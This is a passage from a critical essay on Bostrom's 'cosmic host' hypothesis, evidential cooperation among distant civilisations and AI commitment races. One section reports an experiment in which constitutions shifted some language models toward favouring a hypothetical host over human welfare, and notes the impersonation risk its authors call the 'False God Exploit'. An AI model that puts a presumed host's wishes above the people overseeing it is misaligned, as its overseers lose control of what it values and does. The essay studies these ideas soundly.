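Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several independent ways one could. If we live in a simulation, its makers belong to the host. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, and even a finite universe might be large enough to contain very many. Some versions of cosmic inflation and string theory allow for other universes with civilisations of their own. A god would also qualify. So would a superintelligence that humans build in the future, which is the only route that depends on what we do.

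Modest credences in each route can add up. Someone might give 20% to simulators, 50% to a universe large enough to contain advanced civilisations, and 5% to a god. If these are independent, the probability that at least one is real is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 62%.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics can greatly increase how confident someone should be that they live in a simulation. Suppose that a quantum event with two equally likely outcomes decides whether anyone ever creates simulations, and that any creator makes a million simulated histories. If only one outcome happens, someone who rejects SIA should be about 50% confident that they live in a simulation, as in Kipping's calculation. If both outcomes happen, in branches of equal weight, simulated histories outweigh unsimulated ones by 500,000 to one, and that person should be almost certain that they are simulated.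 But the expected amount of simulated life is the same in either case, so Bostrom thinks that many-worlds may make no immediate practical difference to someone who values outcomes impartially.

The first premise is plausible, but not much follows from it. A simulator could shut down our world at any time, while a civilisation in another universe could never physically affect us. An infinite universe guarantees that powerful civilisations exist, but no one's preferences dominate if those civilisations want incompatible things or care only about what happens within their own borders.

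Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, accepts the argument and calls the host God. He is a religious transhumanist who draws on Mormon scripture, and he thinks it is incoherent to trust that humanity will become superhuman while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. This seems too strong, because someone who thinks that life hardly ever begins can consistently expect our descendants to become superhuman and doubt that anyone within reach already has. She would have to accept that someone somewhere became superhuman before us only if the universe were infinite.

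### What a host might want from strangers

A host might care about distant people out of benevolence, but Bostrom also describes an indirect motive. Suppose one civilisation cares about forests in a second civilisation's territory, and the second protects them only if it predicts that young civilisations like ours keep their promises. The first then has a reason to want us to keep our promises, even if it doesn't care about us for our own sake.

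A host can influence people it does not control by how it treats things they care about, and it may gain control of them later. We might meet an older civilisation, or build a superintelligence that joins the host and governs us. A simulator or god that has not intervened so far might start to, as in religions where God leaves people free during their lives and judges them afterwards. A prudent civilisation would consider who might have power over it in a million years as well as who has it now.

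Many advanced civilisations may have no wishes about distant places. They might be indifferent, believe in leaving others alone, or find that signals take too long to be useful. The host could then be a small minority of the civilisations capable of joining it. It might still be prudent to avoid offending a powerful minority, but it is hard to see why its preferences should morally bind everyone else.

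### When a rule is a norm

The members of a host may disagree. Bostrom describes possibilities ranging from open conflict, through members going their separate ways, to a single united power. He suggests that their values might converge as they develop, perhaps because societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves tend to end up with similar values. Even AIs that escape their makers' control might usually depart from their makers' values in the same way. Members whose values never converge might still coordinate, either through contact or by predicting one another's choices, as in evidential cooperation. They might support a common rule for the same reason that two countries at war can both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

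Civilisations 500 million light years apart would need at least a billion years to exchange one question and answer, and each could check the other's behaviour only at their shared border. Values have not converged on Earth so far. Bostrom replies that this is weak evidence about the future, because technology will profoundly change the conditions in which values develop. This is fair, but it leaves convergence possible, with little evidence for or against it.

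A host can also enforce a rule that is not a norm. Neighbours who keep quiet after midnight follow a norm, because each expects the others to do the same and would lose something if the practice broke down. A prisoner who keeps quiet for fear of a guard is obeying someone who can impose the rule with little effort. If our host were a lone simulator, or one ancient civilisation with overwhelming force, we would, like the prisoner, have a prudential reason to obey, but moral reasons that depend on cooperation or mutual restraint would be much weaker.

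Cannon is more hopeful, arguing that intelligent beings tend to cooperate with others of similar power, and that cooperation among superintelligences would be practically indistinguishable from compassion. This may describe how members of a host would treat one another, but humans are far less powerful than they would be. People who cooperate well with each other still keep animals in factory farms.

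Getting from powerful beings to norms that we could follow takes five assumptions, which the draft mostly leaves in the background:

- The members are rational in some way that we would recognise.
- They can coordinate across enormous distances.
- They have stable preferences about the cosmos at large.
- Some of these preferences bind us morally or make it prudent to comply.
- A superintelligence could find out what they are.

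None of these five assumptions is certain. Octopuses are clever and dexterous but have developed nothing like our technology, so intelligence elsewhere might not produce beings that plan and bargain as we do. Someone who gives each assumption an 80% probability, given the ones before it, should give all five together about 33%. That might justify a little deference when it requires little sacrifice, but it is a weak basis for giving up anything important.

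### Reasons to comply

The prudential reason to respect cosmic norms is that the host may treat us better if we do. The moral reasons depend on what morality is. Bostrom suggests that cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what makes acts right or wrong. If so, respecting them would be part of acting morally.

If morality is something else, we might still owe the host some cooperation, and he offers three everyday comparisons. A passenger in a sleeping compartment has a reason to leave the window open if all the other passengers have asked her to, even if she is strong enough to close it. A guest has a reason to follow the rules of the house, however odd they seem. A new immigrant has a reason to obey the law, including mildly harmful laws that she had no part in making and could break without anyone noticing.

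In all three cases, the newcomer can find out what the others want. The guest and the immigrant also chose to come, while we did not choose to enter anybody's universe. We are most like the passenger, who shares a space that none of its occupants owns. But the others' request gives her a reason to leave the window open, and nobody has asked us for anything.

The host might also know more about morality than we do. If moral truths do not depend on what anyone wants, Bostrom asks, why would a species with our peculiar evolution and troubled history be better at finding them than the average member of the host, which surpasses us at nearly everything else? This is a good reason for humility, but it gives little guidance, because we can guess the host's moral views only by thinking about morality ourselves. Bostrom answers that it can still help to imagine how a question would look to a disinterested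 observer, or to beings that evolved differently. We could also keep resources in reserve until we hear from the host or come closer to its level of understanding.

Leaving everything to our descendants has a drawback, because they may care less about the host's norms even if they know more than we do. Someone who does not know whether she will be strong or weak has a selfish reason to favour fair rules, but she may lose that reason when she learns that she is strong. Matolcsi's scheme has the same problem, so he requires the AI to bind itself before it investigates whether it is in a simulation. Bostrom concludes that the host may care whether we steer now towards a future that would respect its norms.

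### Entitled to only a part

Cosmic norms might limit what a civilisation may take even where nobody could physically stop it. Bostrom suggests that a good citizen might be free to use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes, and might have some legitimate influence over what the norms should be. But it would not decide for itself how hard it could push for its own goals.

He lists several ways of weighing influence, including one vote per person, country, civilisation, joule of usable energy or computing operation. Civilisations might also get more votes if they are older or more powerful, or if they have certain kinds of preferences. He says we should not pick the rule that seems fairest to us and insist on it regardless.

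The choice could make an enormous difference if the same weights also determined how civilisations shared resources. Suppose three civilisations hold 100 similar galaxies between them.

| Civilisation | People | Galaxies held | Share by person | Share by civilisation | Share by energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | 10 billion | 50 | 1% | 33% | 50% |
| A neighbour | 90 billion | 40 | 9% | 33% | 40% |
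| A crowded neighbour | 900 billion | 10 | 90% | 33% | 10% |

We keep all 50 of our galaxies if the rule counts energy, but only one if it counts people. A civilisation that chose the rule for itself would be tempted to pick the one that favoured it, and even an honest civilisation might do so without noticing.

We might lose surprisingly little by giving up galaxies. Bostrom thinks human values are fairly easy to satisfy, since we would much rather be certain of having one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. The expected number of galaxies is the same in both cases, so each extra galaxy must be worth less to us than the one before. Suppose that every doubling of our territory, starting from one galaxy, adds the same amount of value. Reaching all 20 billion reachable galaxies would then take about 34 doublings. If we gave up 99% of the galaxies, we would lose fewer than seven of those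 doublings, or about 19% of the value.

For a total utilitarian, the two options in Bostrom's comparison are equally good, and giving up 99% of the galaxies loses 99% of the value. The comparison is probably right about what most people would choose for themselves, but it doesn't show that a smaller future is nearly as good from an impartial point of view.

Norms might also cover how a civilisation thinks. Bostrom warns that approaching the host with a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong, and adds that game theory "may be morally suspect". This is in tension with his draft's own game-theoretic account of how a host could influence distant regions.

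### An AI that suits the host

An AI might be an excellent cosmic citizen and still do nothing for humans. Bostrom thinks the host plausibly cares more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what the AI wants. An AI with modest goals would be easy to bargain with, and giving it such goals might be technically easier than making it carry out human wishes in full.

He also considers whether the host would want us to align AI with human values. If failures to do so tend to produce AIs with insatiable and conflicting goals, the host may want us to succeed. But if they nearly always produce the same goal, and most of the host's members are AIs that resulted from the same kind of failure, those members may prefer us to fail. So someone who cares about human survival can't assume the host wants it too.

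Bostrom points out that the same words can describe competing goals, so giving a new AI the kinds of goals that others already have may be less fair to them than it seems. If every existing superintelligence wants high reward for itself, a new one that also wants high reward for itself may do the others no good, because they would prefer it to want high reward for them.

### Would the host want superintelligence soon?

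Humans know little about cosmic norms, often have no wish to follow them and can do almost nothing beyond one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms, understand the reasons for complying and act on them across a large region. Bostrom therefore suggests that the host may want us to build one, provided it expects this to make our region go better. A quarrelsome superintelligence might be worse for the host than none, but one that fully shared the host's aims would pose little danger, since it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

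He then asks whether the host would want us to hurry. A century is negligible on a cosmic scale, but even a decade matters somewhat if the host cares about people alive today, because about 60 million of them die each year. (He gives this as 1.4% of the living, but it is less than 0.8% of eight billion.) A ten-year delay would mean about 600 million deaths, roughly half a per cent of everyone who has ever lived. A simulator might also care how much computing power it uses, which could favour either speed or delay. Delaying superintelligence might save computing power if the simulator planned to stop the program in a fixed year, but would make the program run longer if it planned to stop when superintelligence arrived.

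Bostrom is more worried that a delay could become permanent. New weapons might destroy humanity before anyone builds a superintelligence, or a regime might use AI to censor dissent and detect disloyalty so effectively that society never changes again. The risk also depends on how the delay comes about. A company a year ahead of its rivals might pause for six months to check its safety measures, and the rivals would eventually catch up and end the pause. A worldwide six-month ban would be harder to end, because public attitudes might harden and the agencies enforcing it might gain power.

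He thinks timing may also affect what kind of superintelligence we build, but he can't tell in which direction. With more time, researchers are more likely to solve alignment. But computing power may accumulate in the meantime, and an AI that could draw on it might improve more explosively. It is also unclear whether an AI aligned with human values would suit the host better than an unaligned one. He tentatively concludes that the host would disfavour delays that significantly raise the risk that we never build superintelligence. If waiting does not add to that risk, the host may prefer that we solve alignment first, as long as the resulting AI is friendly enough towards it.

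Even this cautious conclusion depends on how bad an uncooperative superintelligence would be. Suppose that without a delay there is a 95% chance that we eventually build a superintelligence and a 60% chance that it is cooperative if we do. A delay changes these to 85% and 65%. The host values a cooperative superintelligence at 1 and having no superintelligence at 0.

| Value to the host of an uncooperative superintelligence | Expected value without delay | Expected value with delay |
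|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

If an uncooperative superintelligence is no worse than none, the host slightly prefers that we do not delay. But if an uncooperative superintelligence is as bad as a cooperative one is good, the host prefers delay, even though delay raises the risk of never building superintelligence from 5% to 15%. So the host's supposed wishes give no general argument against delay.

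Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* without relying on a host. He sets aside simulations, aliens, theology and trade between superintelligences, though he calls such matters "relevant and important", and asks what would be best for people who are already alive. In his simplest model, they can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if it doesn't kill them. Launching it at once therefore raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. When he allows for progress in safety research, he finds that under many assumptions it is best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

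Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's own claim is more limited. He says in a note to the forum version that deciding which timeline is best overall would require weighing other important factors that he has left out.

The draft on the host and the paper on timing both warn against long delays, but for different reasons. If we knew that a fifty-year delay would end safely, it would hardly matter by the draft's standard, but it would still be terrible by the paper's, because most people alive today would die before it ended.

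### How language models respond to the idea

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out cosmic norms. Nobody can test this yet, but *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 post, tested whether a constitution, a document that sets out how an AI should behave, could make existing language models favour the host. ("ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, and "ASI" for artificial superintelligence.)

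The experiment started with a 37-clause constitution based on one that the AI company Anthropic had described publicly. Language models playing six philosophical delegates then proposed amendments. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, lists the delegates as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School and a representative of the host. The experiment combined their proposals into two constitutions, one with a 10% credence in the host's existence and one with 90%. Each model under test read a constitution and then chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms in 30 invented dilemmas.

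With no constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 18% of its answers, compared with 3–7% for two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and 0–11% for two of OpenAI's GPT models. The 90% constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35% and Claude Opus 4.6's by only three percentage points, about one dilemma in 30, but lowered GPT-5.1's. Claude generally favoured human welfare, while GPT favoured reducing suffering.

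Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only abstract reasoning about which policy a group of similar agents should adopt. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure by 25 points, more than the 90% constitution had, so Gemini was not simply responding to talk of aliens. But it also lacked the 90% constitution's rule that preventing severe suffering takes absolute priority. That rule had led several models to decide against the host in a dilemma where serving the host meant leaving trillions of simulated beings in agony, so the missing rule may partly explain the larger shift.

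These effects are small and mostly come from three runs per model, and other models wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions. Gemini's answers may also not be based on careful reading. In two group discussions, its replies repeatedly described the 10% constitution as expressing something like 90% confidence, even when other models quoted the correct wording, though a fault in the post's code could be the cause.

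The models were better at criticising the idea than defending it. In a conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be slightly more sympathetic to the host had essentially given in by the 24th turn. One good objection from that conversation is that, while deferring to powerful aliens could be ordinary caution, learning that we live in a simulation would force us to rethink what our own values mean, and the simulators might expect us to do that for ourselves. Gemini raised the more practical worry that an AI that defers to a host could be vulnerable to anyone who convincingly impersonates one. It called this the "False God Exploit".

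The experiment also bears on whether a superintelligence could discover cosmic norms. Models from different companies responded very differently when given the same constitution, presumably because of their training. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less inclined to favour the host than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and moved 12 points under the 90% constitution, compared with 17. If a future AI claimed to have worked out what the host wants, we would first have to ask whether its developers had trained it to think so.

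## Coordination among rivals and with civilisations never met

An outside power could change how rivals on Earth treat each other, even if neither wants to please it. Suppose two rivals, perhaps two states racing to build advanced AI, can share a prize worth V equally, or one of them can try to seize it all. The attempt succeeds with probability s, and if it fails the attacker gets nothing. Sharing is worth V/2 and seizing is worth s × V on average, so seizing is better only if s is above 1/2.

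A fixed limit leaves this threshold where it is. If the rivals learn that a hidden ruler will confine humanity to the Solar System, V falls enormously, but half the prize and a gamble on the whole of it shrink by the same factor. Having less to win makes them less inclined to fight only if fighting has a cost, c, that does not shrink with the prize, such as ruined cities. Seizing is then better only if

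s × V − c > V/2, or s > 1/2 + c/V.

A conditional limit matters even when fighting causes no losses. If a watcher takes the prize away from seizers with probability q, seizing has an expected value of s × (1 − q) × V, which exceeds V/2 only if s is above 1/(2 × (1 − q)).

| Prize | Cost of fighting | Chance that a watcher strips the seizer | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
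| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.625 |

This is an illustration, not a finding about how states or AI developers behave. Real rivals also worry about being attacked first, and both may overestimate their strength. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, both are above the 0.625 threshold, although they can't both be right. The figure of 0.2 also has to account for doubt about whether a watcher exists. A rival with a 1% credence in a watcher that always punishes seizure needs a chance of success of about 0.505, barely above the 0.5 it would need without a watcher. A watcher might also prefer to deal with a single ruler. If it made the prize a quarter larger for whoever seized it, the threshold would fall to 0.4.

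### Cooperating with a twin

Civilisations too far apart to exchange signals cannot talk, spy on each other or retaliate, as rivals on Earth can, but they might still cooperate if their decisions are similar enough. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) introduces the idea with a prisoner's dilemma between two AIs with identical source code. Suppose each AI can take $5 for itself or have $10 sent to the other. Whatever the other does, taking the $5 leaves an AI $5 better off. But because the two run the same code in the same situation, they will choose alike. Each gets $10 if both send and $5 if both take.

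An evidential decision theorist would send the money, because sending is strong evidence that the other AI sends too, while a causal decision theorist would take the $5, because neither AI's choice affects the other's.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extends this reasoning to civilisations that will never meet. It begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter and must reply without consulting the others. Anyone who cooperates adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and anyone who defects adds $5 to their own. Each player gets $38 if all 20 cooperate and $5 if all 20 defect. A lone defector gets $43, and defecting always looks better to someone who treats the other replies as fixed. When Hofstadter ran a similar game with his friends in 1983, 14 defected and six cooperated,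 several of the six for reasons unrelated to the players' similarity.

Such reasoning seldom matters on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. Oesterheld thinks it matters a great deal in a very large universe, which probably contains many agents who reason about these problems much as we do but want different things. Some of them care about what happens far away, including here. Each can sometimes do a lot for another's goals while giving up little progress toward its own.

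In his example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or help to build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. One of those agents cares mainly about art and lives in a world full of both art and misery. If both reason alike, her decision to help with art is evidence that the other agent will relieve misery.

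### The compromise

Oesterheld recommends that all the cooperating agents pursue the same goal, a weighted sum of what each of them wants. If each agent gave extra weight to its own values, they would miss some opportunities for trade. For example, two agents might each choose between gaining 10 for themselves and giving 11 to the other. Both do better if both give, but a small bias towards their own values would stop them from giving.

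Choosing the weights is hard because there is no common unit for how much different agents want things. Scoring every agent's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1, then counting all agents equally, would give a millionaire no reason to take part, because she would have to spend half her resources on a beggar's wishes and get almost nothing back. Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. He admits that he has no finished formula for this, and that in some cases no set of weights benefits everyone.

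We also know very little about what distant agents want. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either, so we can't assume that ours deserve most of the weight. Given this uncertainty, his practical advice is general. He recommends encouraging ordinary cooperation, tolerance of different moral views and moral reflection, and trying to ensure that future AIs reason well about such cases, since they will be better than us at working out what others want. This seems sensible, and most of it is good advice even if no distant agents exist.

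### Helping those who cannot repay

Agents in this kind of compromise don't have to help the same agents that help them. Oesterheld imagines a long list of people who think alike, each of whom can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person on the list. Nobody can repay the person above. But someone who doesn't know her position should give, because her choice is evidence that the person above her gives too.

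Powerful civilisations may have a reason to spare weak ones. Oesterheld describes a civilisation that discovers a primitive neighbour and could easily destroy it for its resources. If the civilisation doesn't know whether a stronger one is watching, sparing the neighbour is evidence that stronger civilisations spare those below them. He adds that civilisations might hide partly to preserve this uncertainty, because if they all displayed their strength, the strongest would know it had nothing to fear.

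The arrangement can collapse once people know their places on the list. The first person has nobody above her, so she keeps her $2. The second can work this out and keeps his, and so on down the list. A simulator sure of being in base reality, or a watcher sure of having no superior, would be in the first person's position. The argument is therefore weakest for the outside powers that would be most dangerous to us.

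### When the other side is only somewhat similar

No distant civilisation is likely to be our twin. Suppose two agents can each keep a benefit worth b or give the other one worth B. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other agent cooperates if I do, and P(C|D) the probability that it cooperates if I defect. On the evidential view, I should cooperate if

P(C|C) × B > P(C|D) × B + b, or B > b / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

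If the other agent is 80% likely to do whatever I do, the denominator is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so B has to be at least 5/3 times b. This minimum rises steeply as the two agents become less alike.

| Chance that the other agent makes the same choice | How many times larger B must be than b |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1.67 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 51% | 50 |
| 50% | Cooperation is never worthwhile |

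Oesterheld thinks the size of the universe makes up for weak similarity between agents. If there are a billion agents and our cooperation makes each one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more to cooperate. It does not matter if most other agents ignore the idea, because we lose nothing further when they do.

But large numbers multiply the sacrifices as well as the benefits. Suppose a billion distant agents share our values and another billion have different ones. If our cooperation raises the chance that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, ten million agents with our values each give up b, while ten million others each provide B. For cooperation to be worthwhile, B still only has to be larger than b. If the increase is twice as large for agents who share our values, B has to be more than twice b, however many agents there are. Once the universe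 is large enough, its size therefore matters less than whether agents with the same values are more closely linked, which Oesterheld says needs more research.

### What causal decision theorists object to

A causal decision theorist thinks that this reasoning confuses evidence of a good outcome with causing one. My cooperation may be evidence that distant civilisations cooperate too, but they would have done the same if I had defected. Hofstadter answered by comparing the decision to arithmetic. A pupil who works out that 507 divided by 13 is 39 doesn't cause anyone else to get 39, but she can be confident that everyone who divides correctly will. If there is a correct answer to the prisoner's dilemma, everyone who reasons well will arrive at it, and they will all do better if that answer is to cooperate.

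Critics also say that treating choices as evidence leads to foolish decisions in ordinary life. In an example Oesterheld takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death from 99% to 89% for people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% for people without it. But chewers die far more often overall, because most chewers have the gene. It seems that an evidential decision theorist should give up gum because chewing it is evidence that she has the gene, even though giving it up would make her slightly more likely to die.

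Oesterheld has two replies. First, the gene presumably works by causing a craving, so someone who decides by reading the study and applying a theory learns little about her genes from her decision. Second, the gene affects both the chewing and the disease, whereas the twins choose alike because they carry out the same reasoning. Some decision theories distinguish the two cases and recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with the twin. These replies are convincing for identical programs but less so for humans and aliens, whose decisions may depend on temperament, politics and chance as much as on reasoning.

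Knowledge can also remove the link between one person's decision and another's. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts people's replies almost perfectly tells a player in Hofstadter's game that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player now learns almost nothing new about the others from her own choice, so she should defect as well. If the postal worker tells everyone the same thing, nearly everyone defects and the prediction comes true. The players could avoid this by committing to cooperate before hearing any predictions. Some decision theorists want agents to behave as if they had always made such commitments, following whatever policy they would have chosen before learning their situation. They call such agents "updateless".

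A causal decision theorist can accept part of this remedy. If she knew that someone would copy her tonight and make the copies play tomorrow, she would commit to cooperating today, because that would cause every copy to cooperate. But she can't do this with civilisations that already exist. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that it would be foolish for anyone to cooperate with a causal decision theorist in such cases, because she would not cooperate in return. That excludes many people, since in a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% only one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

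No experiment can settle the dispute, because the theories differ only about what would have happened if a copy had chosen differently. If two copies cooperate and do well, a causal decision theorist will say that either would have done even better by defecting.

Oesterheld points out that even a committed causal decision theorist should have some doubt about her theory, so evidential cooperation could still influence her choices. In a large universe, so much depends on correlated decisions that even a small credence in evidential reasoning might outweigh everything else. But this argument requires a common scale for comparing the stakes under rival decision theories, and it would have her act mainly on a view she thinks is false. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of evidential cooperation lists work from 2017 to 2025 but notes that the subject is not currently one of the organisation's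 research priorities.

### Staying at home together

Evidential reasoning also suggests a possible answer to the Fermi question, which is that every civilisation stays at home because it regards its own restraint as evidence that others will show restraint too. *Linked decisions an a "nice" solution for the Fermi paradox*, an online post that traces the idea to Paul Almond, explains why a civilisation might find this attractive. If similar civilisations have all tried to settle the stars, the empty sky means that they failed, and the next one to try will probably fail too. If they have all chosen to stay at home, the empty sky is no reason to expect disaster.

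The post models this as a game in which a long line of players may each push a button. Each push either succeeds, with an unknown probability p, and brings a reward, or fails and brings a penalty. The game ends at the first success, and all the players make the same decision. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/100, the reward is 10 and the penalty is 1. A player who ignores the others would estimate her chance of success at 25.5%, the average of the two values, and expect to gain about 1.8 by pushing.

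But if she pushes, so does everyone before her. It takes two pushes on average to get a success if p is 1/2, and 100 if p is 1/100, so the overall average is 51 pushes for each success. A player who gets a turn and pushes therefore has only a 1 in 51 chance of success, or about 2%, and should expect to lose about 0.8. In general, if u(p) describes how likely she thinks each value of p is, her effective chance of success is

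1 / ∫ (u(p)/p) dp.

This can be far below the ordinary average because low values of p produce so many failed attempts. If u(p) stays above zero as p approaches zero, the integral is infinite, and no finite reward would justify pushing if the line of players is unlimited.

The calculation gives more weight to worlds in which more players get a turn, much as SIA gives more weight to worlds with more observers. Someone who used SSA and counted only players who get a turn would not lower her estimate of p in this way. She might still decide not to push if she cared about all the players, since pushing produces on average one success worth 10 and 50 failures that each lose 1.

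The larger problem is that the idea needs a very high degree of agreement about goals, both within civilisations and among them, as the post acknowledges. The single-dissenter objection therefore applies here too. One group with a self-copying probe could end its civilisation's restraint, and one civilisation that rejects evidential reasoning could settle the space that the others leave empty. Evidential reasoning gives only like-minded civilisations a reason to agree without meeting.

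Oesterheld's compromise seems to favour expanding and using part of the territory for others' goals, because a civilisation that leaves the galaxies alone can't use them to promote what others care about. It might instead favour staying at home if many distant agents want untouched galaxies, or if expansion usually leads to war.

### What makes a bargaining position strong

Civilisations that meet can bargain in more familiar ways. In the grabby model, we would meet another civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each side's bargaining position would depend partly on when it started. Suppose two civilisations start 500 million light years apart, one of them 100 million years earlier, and both expand at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, their borders meet 275 million light years from the older one's origin and 225 million from the younger one's.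 The older one then holds about 1.8 times as much space. But help from the far side of its territory would take about a billion years to reach the border, so its greater size might matter little in an early conflict.

A civilisation can also ask for more if others can check that it keeps its promises. Ordinary cooperation depends on what each side can observe, so each is tempted to pretend to cooperate. AIs might avoid this by letting each other read their source code. Each could then cooperate only if the other does, but it would have to predict the other's prediction of itself, and so on, possibly without end. Oesterheld cites work showing that suitably written programs can sometimes escape this loop. Evidential cooperation needs no checking, and pretending brings no benefit, because a half-hearted effort is evidence that others are making half-hearted efforts too. Matolcsi's offer to a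 victorious AI depends on prediction in a different way, because the AI has to believe that simulators would really reward it.

A civilisation whose goals are easy to satisfy is easier to live with, but this can weaken its bargaining position. Suppose two civilisations dispute 100 galaxies, the loser of a war would keep one, and the fighting itself would destroy nothing. A civilisation that values every galaxy equally would prefer war to an equal share if it had more than an even chance of winning. One for which each doubling of territory adds the same value would need about an 85% chance. A neighbour who knew this could offer it much less than half. If each side were equally likely to win, the more easily satisfied one would accept as few as ten galaxies to avoid a war. Its position would be much stronger if it already had everything it needed and could walk away.

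Internal unity helps a civilisation bargain, because its promises are worth little if some of its colonies might break them. In the discussion of *Linked decisions*, one commenter doubted that any central control could survive once a civilisation had spread to more than a few stars. Another suggested that an AI could lead each part of the expansion, with all the AIs sharing the same goals and an agreed way of settling disputes. The first replied that this would be predetermination, not control, because AIs with the same goals would still act differently in different surroundings. Predetermination might be enough for bargaining if the colonies' behaviour at the border were predictable. A divided civilisation does have one advantage, since its negotiators can hold out for better terms by saying that their colonists will reject anything less.

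### Committing too early

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve to avoid a crash. If both do this at the same moment, they crash. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AIs might do something similar when they bargain.

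He considers agents that care only about the consequences of their actions and not about how a situation came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and "cowards" because they will give in to a credible threat unless it would damage their reputation too much. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do. Each agent would benefit if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit first.

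Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, whenever that commitment is made. A civilisation that accurately predicted a stranger's demands would be in the position of the driver who sees the other's steering wheel fly out of the window, even if the stranger lived in another galaxy and made the demands a million years later. This gives it a reason to commit before it learns what those demands are. The players in the postal worker's game also did better by binding themselves before they learned too much, but they all bound themselves to cooperate, whereas an AI that binds itself early may get the terms wrong.

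Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide, after a little thought, to severely punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both are respectable definitions of a fair deal, but when the AIs meet many years later and discover the difference, they are locked into all-out war.

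Two rules for fair division can differ only slightly. Suppose two AIs have to divide 100 galaxies and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first AI values every galaxy equally, while the second needs four times as many galaxies to be twice as satisfied. The Nash solution gives the first AI about 67 galaxies, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62. If the first AI commits to demanding 67 and the second commits to fighting any demand above 62, they will destroy everything over a difference of five galaxies. A cosmic norm about fair division could prevent this, but only if both AIs knew it before they committed themselves.

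One objection is that an intelligent AI would foresee the war and make a better commitment. *The Commitment Races problem* replies that the pressure to commit early could lead AIs to do so before they were wise enough to see the danger. Another is that threats, giving in to threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans today, so we might expect them to be rare among AIs too. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make a drastic commitment just by changing its own code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would remember that it had given in. He also says he isn't certain this is a big problem. The argument assumes agents that have no objection to bullying in itself and no habit of resisting it, and we don't know whether advanced AIs will be like that.

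*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, initially argued that an AI could avoid a stranger's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the stranger. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thinks the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. That would be enough to save the two AIs that disagree about five galaxies.

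## Why these hypotheses are hard to assess

Nobody has measured the credences that determine whether an AI should accept a simulator's offer or a civilisation should obey a watcher's rules. A power able to limit us could probably also hide from us. Even someone certain that an outside power existed would have to work out what it wanted, which is hard because for almost anything one power might reward, another might reward the opposite.

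### What we could observe

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. A watcher that hides perfectly leaves our world looking exactly as it would if nobody were watching, so nothing we see can help us tell the two cases apart. This doesn't make such a watcher improbable, but our credence in it has to come from general arguments, such as those about how common civilisations are likely to be. If those arguments are wrong, we can't correct the error by observation.

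A power that wanted us to know about it could easily tell us. If the stars moved to spell out a sentence, almost everyone would conclude that somebody had arranged it, although it would be hard to tell whether we lived in a simulation or under a false sky. A power that tried to hide might make mistakes, and scientists can look for those.

Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, considered what evidence a careless simulator might leave behind. Physicists who study the strong nuclear force already simulate patches of space a few times the width of a proton by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. If our universe ran on a similar cubic grid, a particle with a wavelength close to the grid spacing would travel differently along the edges of the cubes than along their diagonals, while one with a much longer wavelength would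 behave almost normally.

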